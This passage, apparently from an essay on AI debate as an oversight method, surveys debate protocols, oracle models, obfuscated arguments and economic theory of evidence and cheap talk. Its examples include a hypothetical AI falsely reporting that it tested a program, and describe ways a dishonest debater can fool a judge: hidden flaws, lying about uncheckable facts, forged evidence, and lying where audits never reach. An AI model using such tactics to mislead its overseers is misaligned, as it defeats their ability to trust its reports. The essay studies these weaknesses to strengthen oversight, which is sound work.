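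This version needs an extra condition, because tiny errors at many steps can add up. If every probability the oracle uses shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times δ, for some fixed K. The number of queries grows with the square of K but not with the length of the computation. Still, with K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about twenty million samples to settle one disputed step.

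Random answers model noise, which is different from ignorance. Suppose the raters have never seen coin 15, and 70% of them guess heads. Alice wins by stating 0.7 whether the coin shows heads or tails, because the protocol rewards her for correctly forecasting what uninformed people will guess.

### A judge who can answer "I don't know"

The setup in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) is much closer to the closed room. The debaters and the judge have separate oracles, and each oracle can return "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle gives the same answer as the judge's to every question the judge's can answer, and can possibly answer others too. If asked whether coin 15 landed tails, the debaters' oracle would return "yes" and the judge's would return "I don't know".

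The paper notes that for some pairs of oracles "there is no hope of doing anything interesting" with the judge's oracle alone. It therefore assumes that the two oracles are related. A program that consults only the judge's oracle must be able to reproduce any single answer from the debaters' oracle, in a number of steps given by a cost function. This means that a person could work out, in enough steps, whatever the debaters see in one step.

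This assumption fits the two grandmasters. They can see at a glance that White is winning, while the onlooker needs that claim expanded into a large but finite collection of moves and replies. Under this assumption, debate could also require much less writing. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in a thousand steps of its own, each of which expands into a thousand steps that a person can judge. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes her own thousand, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, she writes two thousand.

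A bare observation has no such expansion. Take any program meant to work out coin 15 from the judge's oracle. If nothing the judge can query depends on the coin, every query gets the same reply whether the coin shows heads or tails. The program therefore runs identically and prints the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The cost function has no value here, because running the program for longer doesn't help.

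Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some AI computations may not break into steps that people can judge. They reply with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard model of computation can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgement and the AI system's processing are both computations, they argue, a version of the AI's computation made of steps people can judge would be at most polynomially longer. They concede that this version may still be far too long to write down, for instance if it is as long as all the text a model learned from.

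The reply is good as far as processing goes, but a computation also has inputs. Consider two identical cash registers, only one of which has rung up the day's sales. Each can imitate the other with no slowdown, yet no sequence of keys on the idle one will bring up the day's total. After the debaters have looked into the room, they are like the register that rang up the sales, and the judge is like the idle one.

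Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) start from the same thesis in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that if physical computers cannot efficiently solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in facts about the world that people haven't learned. If that is right, the problem looks more serious, because much of what a future system knows may not break down into steps its judge can check.

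### Flaws nobody can find and facts both debaters know

The two-oracle model has another difficulty, which people sometimes confuse with a missing fact. Barnes and Christiano call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater builds a long, flawed argument so that neither debater can locate the flaw.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one would be on the way to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. The honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the fast test works.

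Barnes and Christiano found that people could do this without cryptography for every physics question they had been studying. The debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about an even chance of being true even if the overall answer is wrong. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. In the examples Barnes and Christiano drew up, debaters sometimes ended on a sub-claim that one side called certain and the other 96% likely, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win.

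With an obfuscated argument, the judge could check the false step if someone could point to it. At coin 15, Bob can point to the false step immediately, but this doesn't help because the judge has no way to check it.

| Dispute | Does Bob know which step is false? | Could the judge check that step? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the primes up to 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Whether RSA-2048 has a factor below or above X | No | Yes |
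| Coin 15 in the closed room | Yes | No |
| A drug's side effect, learned from deleted hospital records | Often not | No |

To show that Alice claims to know things she doesn't, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob could multiply two primes, give the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and ask her where its factors lie. Bob chose the primes, so he would recognise a confident false answer. When a reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know", the reply was a concession that nobody had yet found a useful way to formalise when two problems are similar enough for such a test. Even a perfected version would not help with the coin, because Alice knows how it landed and is lying about it.

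### Protocols that tolerate weak links

The next two protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by changing what Bob has to do. The first, prover-estimator debate, dates from 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the protocol's current form and corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right. Suppose she has hidden one flaw among ten sub-claims and neither of them can find it. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick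 a true one, where he is off by 0.1, and if she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01.

This protects Bob from false arguments he can't take apart, but he could also beat a true argument by slightly doubting every part of it. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if the probability of each sub-claim changes by at most ε, the probability of the main claim changes by at most ρ times ε, where ρ is a modest number. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works and the question is whether a majority do, ρ is 4. If an argument has a hundred links and fails when any one of them does, ρ is 100, and the protocol will tend to reject the argument even if it is true. Only completeness requires stability, so a false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable.

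None of this relieves the judge of the last step. In the final round Alice receives

*a* × (*J* − *p*),

where *J* is the judge's answer (1 for true, 0 for false), *p* is Bob's probability, and *a* is +1 if Alice says the probability is too low and −1 if she says it is too high. She can also choose 0 and take nothing. Now let the final claim be that coin 15 shows heads, and let seven judges in ten guess heads. The average of *J* is 0.7. If Bob states any other figure, Alice can pick the right direction and profit from the difference. His best estimate is 0.7 even though he has seen the coin, and it stays at 0.7 whichever way the coin fell. The payment rule trains him to predict the judge.

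The paper's own example shows how easily a debate can end on a plain fact. Two AI systems argue about whether a large change to a program is correct. They narrow the dispute to a function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is running on the company's live system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the human judge can "quickly check" the version, but an outside auditor without a login to that system could not.

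In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments. The prover-estimator theorem holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. The newer protocol's guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Alice again lists sub-claims and states which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors among them. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using calculated probabilities. If Alice's main claim is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, and after d rounds he has caught her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, the bound is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions catch a lie 95% of the time.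 If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, checking every claim at the third level would mean examining 970,299.

Bob needs to understand only how the argument fits together and doesn't have to know whether any sub-claim is true. This solves the problem of flaws nobody can find, and it also means the protocol doesn't use anything Bob knows about the facts. At the last step, Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's oracle and loses otherwise.

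Stability offers some protection against missing facts if few are missing. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support her conclusion when at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so checking one at random exposes a false claim about a quarter of the time. If the judge cannot check ten of the papers, he has to give Alice the benefit of the doubt on them so that she doesn't lose when she is honest. She can then hide ten false claims there, but at least seven remain among the papers the judge can check, and a random check still exposes her about one time in nine. If there are 17 papers the judge cannot check, she can hide all of her false claims and never lose.

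Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. Any method that reliably finds the right answer must make a number of queries proportional to ρ^d. To make this bound as strong as possible, they assume Bob is honest and treat him and the judge as a single investigator, so the judge knows whatever Bob looks up. Under that assumption, the coin 15 problem takes only one query. It is hard in a debate because the judge has no reason to believe the debater who made the query.

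### Oracles that give wrong answers

A judge who cannot check a fact may guess, and the guess looks like any other answer. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether its results hold when the oracle is wrong on some questions. In 2025, Irving addressed this question with the rule that lets Bob overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions.

The rule is hard to carry out because Bob would have to list in advance every question on which he would overrule the judge, and that list is far too long to write. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The debaters ask Cliff whether to overrule the judge on each question that comes up, then restore him to his saved state so that earlier questions cannot influence his later answers. Asking Cliff a random sample of questions shows whether he overrules the judge too often. The drawback is that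 Cliff must have thought through a great many questions before anyone asks them.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about human error that experiments could test. But many of the questions at stake have no independent record of the truth to compare people's answers with, so nobody can measure how often people get them wrong.

Dai got two answers. The first was that researchers could compare an ordinary judge with a team of experts who have much more time, since more effort sometimes produces better answers. The second was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. The first seems reasonable for errors of reasoning, but experts outside a closed room know no more about the coin than one person does. The second finds how much tolerance the system can have while still making progress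 on useful tasks. It doesn't measure the judge's errors, which may require more tolerance than that.

Missing facts tend to be easier to spot than mistakes, because people can often tell which claims they can't check but usually can't tell which of their beliefs are wrong. A developer could go through the claims on which trained debaters end their disputes and count those the judge could not settle, without knowing whether any of them are true. The count would miss claims that judges wrongly believe they have checked.

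Even a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who never see the true answers and must learn how the judge decides from one verdict after another. Suppose the best fixed method of learning makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k corrupted verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, whatever the debaters do. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels.

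Apart from those corrupted rounds, they assume that exactly one answer to each question can be defended before the judge against every reply, and that this answer is the true one. In their model, the judge's verdict depends only on the question and the arguments. The defensible answer to "How did coin 15 land?" is therefore the same whether it landed heads or tails, so no such judge satisfies the assumption in both cases.

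### One prover and a database

Chen and colleagues instead doubt debate's assumption that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), they therefore return to a single prover and study how much of IP = PSPACE they can preserve when the computation calls an oracle such as human judgement or the web.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no system of this kind works for all computations with all oracles. If the output depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for cases where the output is less sensitive to individual answers or the problem has some structure.

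In the first case, the output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short digital fingerprint of it, which prevents later changes. The prover then shows that the output follows from the list, and the judge checks randomly chosen entries against the oracle. Suppose the output can withstand errors in 1% of the entries. If more than 1% are false, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The judge could also tolerate a few uncheckable entries. If these make up 0.5% of the list, the judge has to show that errors in the rest stay below the remaining 0.5%, which takes roughly twice as many checks.

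In the second case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, which makes the algebra of IP = PSPACE work again. Chen and colleagues note that one can extend any database of yes-or-no entries into such a polynomial. The judge then needs to query the polynomial only once, at a random point, which is the equivalent of asking for coin 7. Somebody has to compute the value at that point, and because it generally depends on every entry, the judge needs a trustworthy party that has processed the entire database.

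Both methods verify that a computation used the oracle's answers correctly. If the oracle is the web and a page is false, a flawless proof that relies on that page will carry the falsehood into its conclusion. That may be acceptable when the question is what a set of documents contains, but less so when it is whether the people who wrote them told the truth.

### When every revealed fact is true

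In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters reveal only real features of the world. The model shows what can still go wrong in a debate when nobody disputes the facts.

One problem is that some answers take more evidence to establish than others. Suppose the question is whether all twenty coins show heads, and they do. Each debater has ten turns. Alice reveals ten heads, while Bob, who argues for the false answer, spends his turns on true but irrelevant facts. Ten coins remain unseen, so a judge who assumes fair coins puts the chance that all twenty show heads at 1 in 1,024. Alice loses, even though she is right and every fact presented is true, because she needed ten more turns to reveal the remaining coins.

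Bob can also stall by revealing a true fact that seems to ruin Alice's case. Alice must then use a turn to reveal another fact that explains it away. If Bob has enough such facts, the judge runs out of patience before Alice reaches her main evidence.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. If the debaters' rewards change much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But in the closed room, a judge who always sides with heads passes this test every time, even when the coin shows tails.

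## What economics says about opposed experts with and without proof

Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled a problem similar to AI debate, in which informed parties try to sway a decision-maker who knows less, as lawyers do with a judge or a seller does with a buyer. What the decision-maker can learn depends largely on what the parties can prove. Sometimes they have hard evidence, such as a photograph nobody could fake, and sometimes only *cheap talk*, meaning statements they can make just as easily whether or not they are true. Most real disputes fall between these extremes, where economic theory is most useful to a debate judge.

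### Why a seller who cannot lie ends up disclosing

In *Hotelling Lectures*, Lipman (2023) traces the theory of hard evidence to two papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*. The theory's central result is that a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie ends up revealing everything.

Suppose used cars come in four equally common qualities, worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000. Every seller has a genuine inspection report, which she can show or withhold, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. If all the sellers withheld their reports, buyers would pay the average, £2,500. The owners of the £3,000 and £4,000 cars would then do better by showing their reports. Only owners of £1,000 and £2,000 cars would still withhold theirs, so buyers would pay them £1,500, and the owners of the £2,000 cars would do better by showing their reports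 too. Buyers could then infer that any seller who withheld her report had a £1,000 car. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Full disclosure depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a report. Lipman describes Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which some sellers have no evidence to show. Suppose half the cars of each quality were never inspected. Out of eight typical sellers, four have no report, and the two whose reports value their cars at £1,000 and £2,000 hide them. The six silent sellers' cars are worth £13,000 in total, so buyers pay about £2,167 for each. The owner of a £4,000 car without a report gets the same price as someone hiding a bad report.

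Unravelling can also stop when the buyer makes a yes-or-no decision. If every car has a fixed price of £2,000, a buyer who knows that the average car is worth £2,500 may buy without asking for reports. The owner of the best car then gains nothing by showing her report, so the buyer can no longer infer from a seller's silence that the car is bad, and some buyers end up with a car worth £1,000. Lipman shows that this outcome can be stable, although full disclosure is stable too. A debate judge makes a similar yes-or-no decision.

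An opponent can prevent this mistake. A rival dealer who has copies of all the reports and wants the sale to fail will show the buyer the £1,000 report. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this kind of competition with a naive listener, who infers nothing from silence. Wikipedia's article *Paul Milgrom* lists their conditions: the parties are equally well informed, both have verifiable evidence of the truth, and one of them prefers the decision a fully informed listener would make. If the rival wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, any wrong price gives one of them a reason to show the report.

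In a debate between a true answer and a false one, one debater always argues for the truth. Both debaters have seen coin 15, but neither has evidence to show the judge.

### What experts can convey by talk alone

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. Suppose a city council must decide what share of its budget to spend on roads. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and only the council's engineer knows it. She wants the council to spend 10 percentage points more than the right share, and the further its decision is from what she wants, the more she dislikes it.

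If the council believed exact figures, she would add 10 to every one. But she can still credibly say whether the right share is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The council spends 15 per cent after "low" and 65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right share is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When it is lower, she prefers 15 to 65, and when it is higher, she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. With a bias of 10 points, she cannot credibly report more than two ranges.

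Even this rough message is informative only because what she wants changes with the facts. If the right share is 5 per cent, she doesn't want the council to spend 65 per cent. An engineer who always wanted as much as possible would say "high" every time, and the council would learn nothing.

The council might do better with a second engineer who has the same bias. If both report at the same time and the council follows the lower figure, neither can gain by exaggerating while the other tells the truth. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, credits this observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who published their model of expertise in 2001. Krishna and Morgan also proved that the experts cannot reveal everything if they report one after the other. For example, when the right share is 50, one engineer can say 55, and her colleague, who would like 60,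 will repeat it.

Experts with opposite biases can also be informative. Suppose the council hears from the engineer and from a treasurer who wants 10 points less than the right share. Battaglini proves that simultaneous reports can fully reveal a fact measured on a single scale if the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible facts. Here the biases add up to 20 points, which is below the limit of 50. The council can discourage lying by responding to some disagreements with a decision that the liar would dislike even more than the right one. But Battaglini doubts that people would behave this way, because the experts would no longer report truthfully if they had even a tiny chance of being mistaken about the facts.

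The published version, Battaglini (2002), has a much more hopeful result for decisions with several dimensions. Suppose the council sets spending on both roads and parks. The engineer wants too much spent on roads and the head gardener wants too much spent on parks, but each agrees with the council about the other budget. If the council asks the engineer only about parks and the gardener only about roads, neither gains by lying. In most cases such an arrangement reveals everything, however strong the experts' biases are.

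For a decision with two dimensions, the 1999 version shows that three features of the experts' preferences are enough:

- The decision each expert wants changes with the facts.
- Each expert cares about the outcome in both dimensions, and likes it less the further it is from a personal ideal.
- The two experts' ideals do not lie on one straight line through the listener's ideal. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the experts' ideals, measured from the listener's, then *x*₁ must not equal α*x*₂ for any number α.

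A pure win-or-lose contest has none of these features. Alice wants to win whether coin 15 shows heads or tails. She wants her chance of winning to be as high as possible and Bob wants it to be as low as possible, so their interests are directly opposed on a single dimension. Debating twenty coins instead of one would give them more facts to discuss, but they would still care only about Alice's chance of winning.

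*Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) generalizes the earlier point about coin 15. No procedure can track the facts if nobody can present evidence and the parties want the same things whatever the facts are. Adding rounds, changing the speaking order, or imposing fines based only on what the debaters say would not help.

### How little proof is enough

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) asked how much speakers must be able to prove for a decision-maker to work out the truth. They found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" when the decision-maker knows the speakers have conflicting preferences.

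Lipman illustrates the idea with a trial over damages. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high award and has no evidence. The defence lawyer wants a low award and can present one piece of evidence, which proves that the damages are *not* some particular figure. On its own, this evidence is very weak, because if a hundred figures are possible, it still leaves ninety-nine.

The lawyers speak in turn, and the judge follows a simple rule:

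1. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure.
2. The defence lawyer may prove that this figure is wrong, and names another.
3. If the defence has disproved the plaintiff's figure, the judge awards the defence's figure. Otherwise, the judge awards the plaintiff's.

Suppose the true damages are £20,000 and the possible figures are £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims £40,000, the defence disproves it and names £10,000, which the judge awards. If she claims £20,000, the defence cannot disprove it, and her client gets £20,000. She therefore does best by telling the truth.

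More generally, the rule works whenever the defence can disprove every false figure the plaintiff's lawyer might name. A true figure always stands. After disproving a false one, the defence lawyer can name any figure, including the true one, so he never does worse than if the plaintiff's lawyer had told the truth. Since the two lawyers want opposite things, the plaintiff's lawyer gains nothing by naming a false figure.

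The judge does not need to know which figures are possible or how much each side values winning. But the defence has to speak second. Lipman notes that the method fails if the lawyers speak at the same time, because the defence must then choose which figure to disprove before hearing the claim.

This is encouraging for AI debate, since Bob may be able to show that Alice's answer is wrong even when nobody can prove the right one. Suppose Alice says that a sealed crate weighs 80 kilograms, and the judge has a scale that shows only whether a crate weighs exactly a chosen amount. Bob can ask the judge to test 80, and if the crate weighs anything else, Alice loses, though the judge still doesn't know its weight. This approach doesn't work for coin 15, because disproving heads would prove tails.

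A listener can sometimes learn which of two answers is true even if only one of them can be proved. Ben-Porath and Lipman use the example of a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can prove it by playing a piece. Someone who can't play can only make random noises, which don't prove they can't play because a pianist could make them too. If the listener assumes that a person can't play until they do, the listener will be right about pianists and non-pianists alike, provided the pianist wants to convince the listener and has a piano.

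Ben-Porath and Lipman generalize this into a condition called *measurability*, which requires that whenever the right decision differs between two possible situations, the evidence available to at least one party differs too. The piano example meets the condition because only a pianist can play a piece. Coin 15 fails it if neither debater has any evidence to show.

When the parties' preferences do not depend on the facts, no procedure can guarantee the right decision without measurability. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that measurability is also sufficient for two or more parties if the decision-maker can impose large enough fines and there are certain limits on how much the parties care about the decision. Nobody pays a fine when everyone plays as predicted. Banerjee, Chen and Sun, in *Direct implementation with evidence*, later achieved this with two parties who report the facts directly and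 support their reports with evidence.

### A listener who can check only one thing

Even when every fact can be checked, the listener may have time to check only one. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) look for the rule that leads such a listener to make the fewest mistakes.

In one of their examples, a worker has had two previous jobs. An employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both, but has time to interview only one former employer. The worker knows how he did and wants to be hired regardless. Suppose he is equally likely to have done well in both jobs, only in the first, or only in the second.

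All three can say that they did well in both. Whatever the employer then does, she will make a mistake with at least one of them:

- If she rejects the claim without checking, she turns away the good worker.
- If she checks the first job, she hires the worker who did well only there.
- If she checks the second job, she hires the worker who did well only there.

Choosing among these options at random does not help. The chances of a mistake with the three workers add up to at least one, a constraint Glazer and Rubinstein call the *L-principle*. With equal numbers of each worker, the employer is therefore wrong at least a third of the time. Rejecting everyone gives exactly that error rate, and so does checking one of the two jobs at random. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with one speaker, two facts and one accurate check, the best rule never has an error rate above one third and needs no random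 device more complicated than a fair coin.

Talk can still help here by directing the check. Suppose each job has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire workers whose two scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores what the worker says, her lowest possible error rate is one quarter, which she can reach, for example, by checking the first job and requiring a score of at least one half. If she lets him choose which job she checks and requires a score of at least two thirds, her error rate falls to one sixth. She doesn't have to take his word for anything, because she checks the score herself.

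Glazer and Rubinstein had studied two opposing speakers three years earlier. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), a listener wants to side with whichever debater has at least three of five facts in his favour. Each fact favours one debater or the other, so there are 32 possible combinations. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener can hear only two arguments in total. A debater can reveal only facts that support his own side, and cannot lie about them.

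The best rule for each format makes a different number of mistakes across the 32 combinations:

| Format | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | 4 |
| Each debater presents one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents a fact, then the other replies | 3 |

Under the best rules for the reply format, some replies count for more than others, even though all the facts carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already reason this way. They asked students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals in which an opponent had shown that standards had fallen in Bangkok. The students could answer with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 per cent chose any other city. A listener who expects Manila may treat any other reply as an admission that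 standards fell in Manila too.

The three remaining mistakes disappear if one debater can also make claims without proving them. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which one side claims that three facts are in its favour, and the other wins only by showing that one of them is not. Suppose the question is whether most of five coins show heads. If they do, Alice can list three that show heads and Bob has no answer. If they don't, at most two show heads, so any three coins Alice lists must include one showing tails, which Bob can reveal. The judge always reaches the right verdict after looking at no more than one coin, because Alice's list, though it proves nothing by itself, establishes what Bob has to disprove.

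If one of the five coins is in the closed room, Bob cannot show it to the judge. When the other four show two heads and two tails, Alice can list the two heads and the hidden coin, and she wins even if the hidden coin shows tails. This gives the wrong verdict in 6 of the 32 combinations. The judge could forbid her to list the hidden coin, but then she wrongly loses when the visible coins are evenly split and the hidden coin shows heads, which happens in another 6 combinations. The verdict is correct in the other 20 under either rule, because the four visible coins already decide the majority.

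### What carries over to a debate judge

AI debate already has many of the features that make partial proof useful. The debaters want opposite verdicts, Alice commits to her case before Bob responds, and Bob chooses which part of it to attack. The results suggest that a judge can let Alice make claims without proof, as long as Bob can disprove any that are false. The ability to disprove false claims may therefore matter more than the ability to prove true ones when designers decide what evidence to give debaters.

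The economic models assume, though, that Bob knows the truth and has the evidence he needs. The damages rule fails if the defence lawyer doesn't notice that a figure is false or can't prove it is. The plaintiff's lawyer would then name that figure if it was higher than the true one. An AI debater that misremembers a document could leave the judge in the same position.

The judge also has to follow the rule. In the damages case, that means awarding the plaintiff's figure whenever the defence fails to disprove it, however confidently the defence objects. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper shows that a listener who understands the speaker's strategy has no reason to depart from the best rule after hearing the claim. But a judge who just finds one speaker more convincing may not reason that way.

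Ben-Porath and Lipman's results hold even if parties can forge evidence, as long as forging it costs them something, however little. But their main results rely on fines. In a debate without fines, Bob would forge a photograph of coin 15 whenever winning was worth more to him than the cost of forging it.

Perhaps the hardest assumption to meet is that the judge knows what the debaters could have proved. This knowledge lets the judge draw conclusions from a debater's silence. If an insurance clerk knows that a camera covers the crossroads and that both drivers have the footage, the clerk can infer that a driver who doesn't show it is probably hiding something. The clerk may learn very little from the missing footage without knowing whether there was a camera.

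Suppose a hundred closed rooms each contain one coin, and 90 of the coins show tails. A camera in each room can produce an unforgeable photograph of tails but cannot photograph heads. If the cameras always work, the judge should treat a missing photograph as proof of heads, and will be right in every room. If they work only half the time, Bob can prove tails in only 45 of the 90 tails rooms, and a judge who still treats a missing photograph as proof of heads is wrong in the other 45. Treating it as a sign of tails would reduce the mistakes to 10, but an honest Alice would then lose in every room where the coin shows heads.

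The judge therefore needs to know how often the cameras work before deciding what a missing photograph means. A supervisor who has never seen the records available to an AI system may have no way to estimate how often proof would be available, and the debaters have an incentive to disagree about it.

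## How an honest debater can win a dispute over a fact

Bob knows how coin 15 landed, but a liar in his place could say everything he says, and nothing that happens later would let the judge tell them apart. A remedy can give Bob evidence to show, give the judge evidence from another source, penalize lying, lead the liar into a mistake, or change what the debaters are rewarded for. Researchers have tried all five, and each works much better for some kinds of fact than for others.

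### Revealing a fact only when someone disputes it

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two people look at a photograph that the judge can't see. One argues that it shows a cat and the other that it shows a dog. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on a blank frame for the judge. Each may also reveal a single pixel, and neither can fake a pixel.

One pixel is far too little to identify a cat, but most of its value comes from not using it:

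1. Alice claims that a certain pixel is green.
2. If that is false, Bob reveals the pixel and wins.
3. If Bob leaves the pixel hidden, the judge takes the claim as true.

Alice can truthfully describe a thousand pixels, and the judge can believe her without seeing any of them, because Bob could have ended the debate if even one description were false. If Bob falsely denies a true description, Alice can reveal that pixel herself. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players understood it. They suggested a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page, in which only one word can be revealed.

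The pixel is hard evidence, which the debaters at coin 15 lack. As in the trial over damages, Bob's ability to disprove a false claim matters most, so the rules have to let him reveal the kind of evidence that would disprove it. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, debaters could show only pixels that contained ink, and the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules didn't allow it.

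The same arrangement would suit an AI system that has read a company's million emails and an auditor who has time to open only one. It wouldn't help with an unrecorded conversation between two managers. If Bob has no evidence to reveal, his failure to reveal any isn't a concession, and a judge who treats it as one will believe whatever Alice says about the conversation.

### Making the lie fit its surroundings

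Irving and colleagues also describe how a debate about the photograph might go before anyone reveals a pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it's an eye, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't, and eventually he lies about a pixel that Alice can reveal.

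An honest debater can win a dispute over a fact the judge can't check directly by pointing to evidence that would differ depending on whether the disputed claim is true. Suppose an AI system reports that it tested a program all night, but the test log is gone. Testing all night would have used about eight hours of processor time. If the billing record shows twenty minutes, the judge has good reason to reject the report.

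Clues like this can add up quickly. Suppose a clue always appears when a claim is true and appears one time in ten when it is false. A judge who starts at 50% should go to about 91% after one clue and 99% after two, if the clues are independent. But a liar who knows the surrounding facts won't choose a lie at random. Alice will look for one that fits the billing record, perhaps by claiming that she ran a shorter test. Making her commit to a story early helps. In the digit trial, liars did much better when they could change the false digit during the debate.

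A debater can lie about some facts without contradicting any other fact. For example, if coin 15 had landed the other way up, everything else in the room would look the same.

### Asking for evidence

Most questions don't involve a picture to uncover. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described a more general approach that researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic were pursuing. Two AI debaters, A and B, argue for the two possible answers, and a human judge states how confident they are in each. If the judge is 75% confident in A's answer, A receives a small reward and B a small penalty.

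Debaters have to support any factual claim with evidence that suits the task, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the judge can run. The judge should stay at 50–50 until the evidence is fully satisfactory, even if one side has plainly argued better. Bowman is content for many debates to end undecided, as long as the judge decides the others correctly.

A true claim can therefore fail because nobody wrote it down. Bowman mentions a chemistry question involving a bright yellow intermediate product, and guesses that many papers on such compounds don't mention the colour. A chemist who has made the compound knows it is yellow, but may have trouble proving it from published sources.

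A false claim can also succeed when it is backed by an authentic quotation from a page that is wrong. Suppose 500 web pages state the safe dose of a drug and five are wrong. If one citation is enough, Alice can support the wrong dose as easily as Bob can support the right one. Bob does better if he can cite the other 495 pages, although the judge then has to decide whether those pages are independent or copied from one another. Counting pages is useless if Alice can publish her own.

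The judge can run code to see whether it works, but only on the inputs that the judge tries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which AI judges wrongly accepted solutions to programming problems. In 35% to 70% of those cases, depending on the models, the judge had run only the tests that the debaters supplied. A sorting program might handle all three of Alice's lists but fail on any list with a repeated number. The judge should therefore choose some of the inputs, or let Bob choose them.

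### Checking later and penalising lies

A judge who can't check a fact today may be able to check it next month, or may have the means to check some facts but not all. The possibility of a check can then keep a debater honest even about claims that nobody ever checks.

Let *g* be what a debater gains from a successful lie, compared with telling the truth. Let *q* be the chance that an audit later uncovers the fact, and let *L* be how much worse off the audit leaves a liar than an honest debater. On average, lying instead of telling the truth is worth

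(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*.

This is the same as *g* − *q* × (*g* + *L*), so honesty pays better when

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the penalty equals the gain, audits have to happen more than half the time. If the penalty is nine times the gain, auditing more than one time in ten is enough. Opening the closed room one time in fifty works if the penalty is more than 49 times the gain.

When *q* is zero, the lie is worth *g* however large the penalty is. Here *q* must be the chance that the particular claim is audited, and debaters may know which claims won't be. Suppose an overseer audits a tenth of the claims about coins on the table but never enters the closed room. Alice can then lie about a coin in the room with no risk of an audit.

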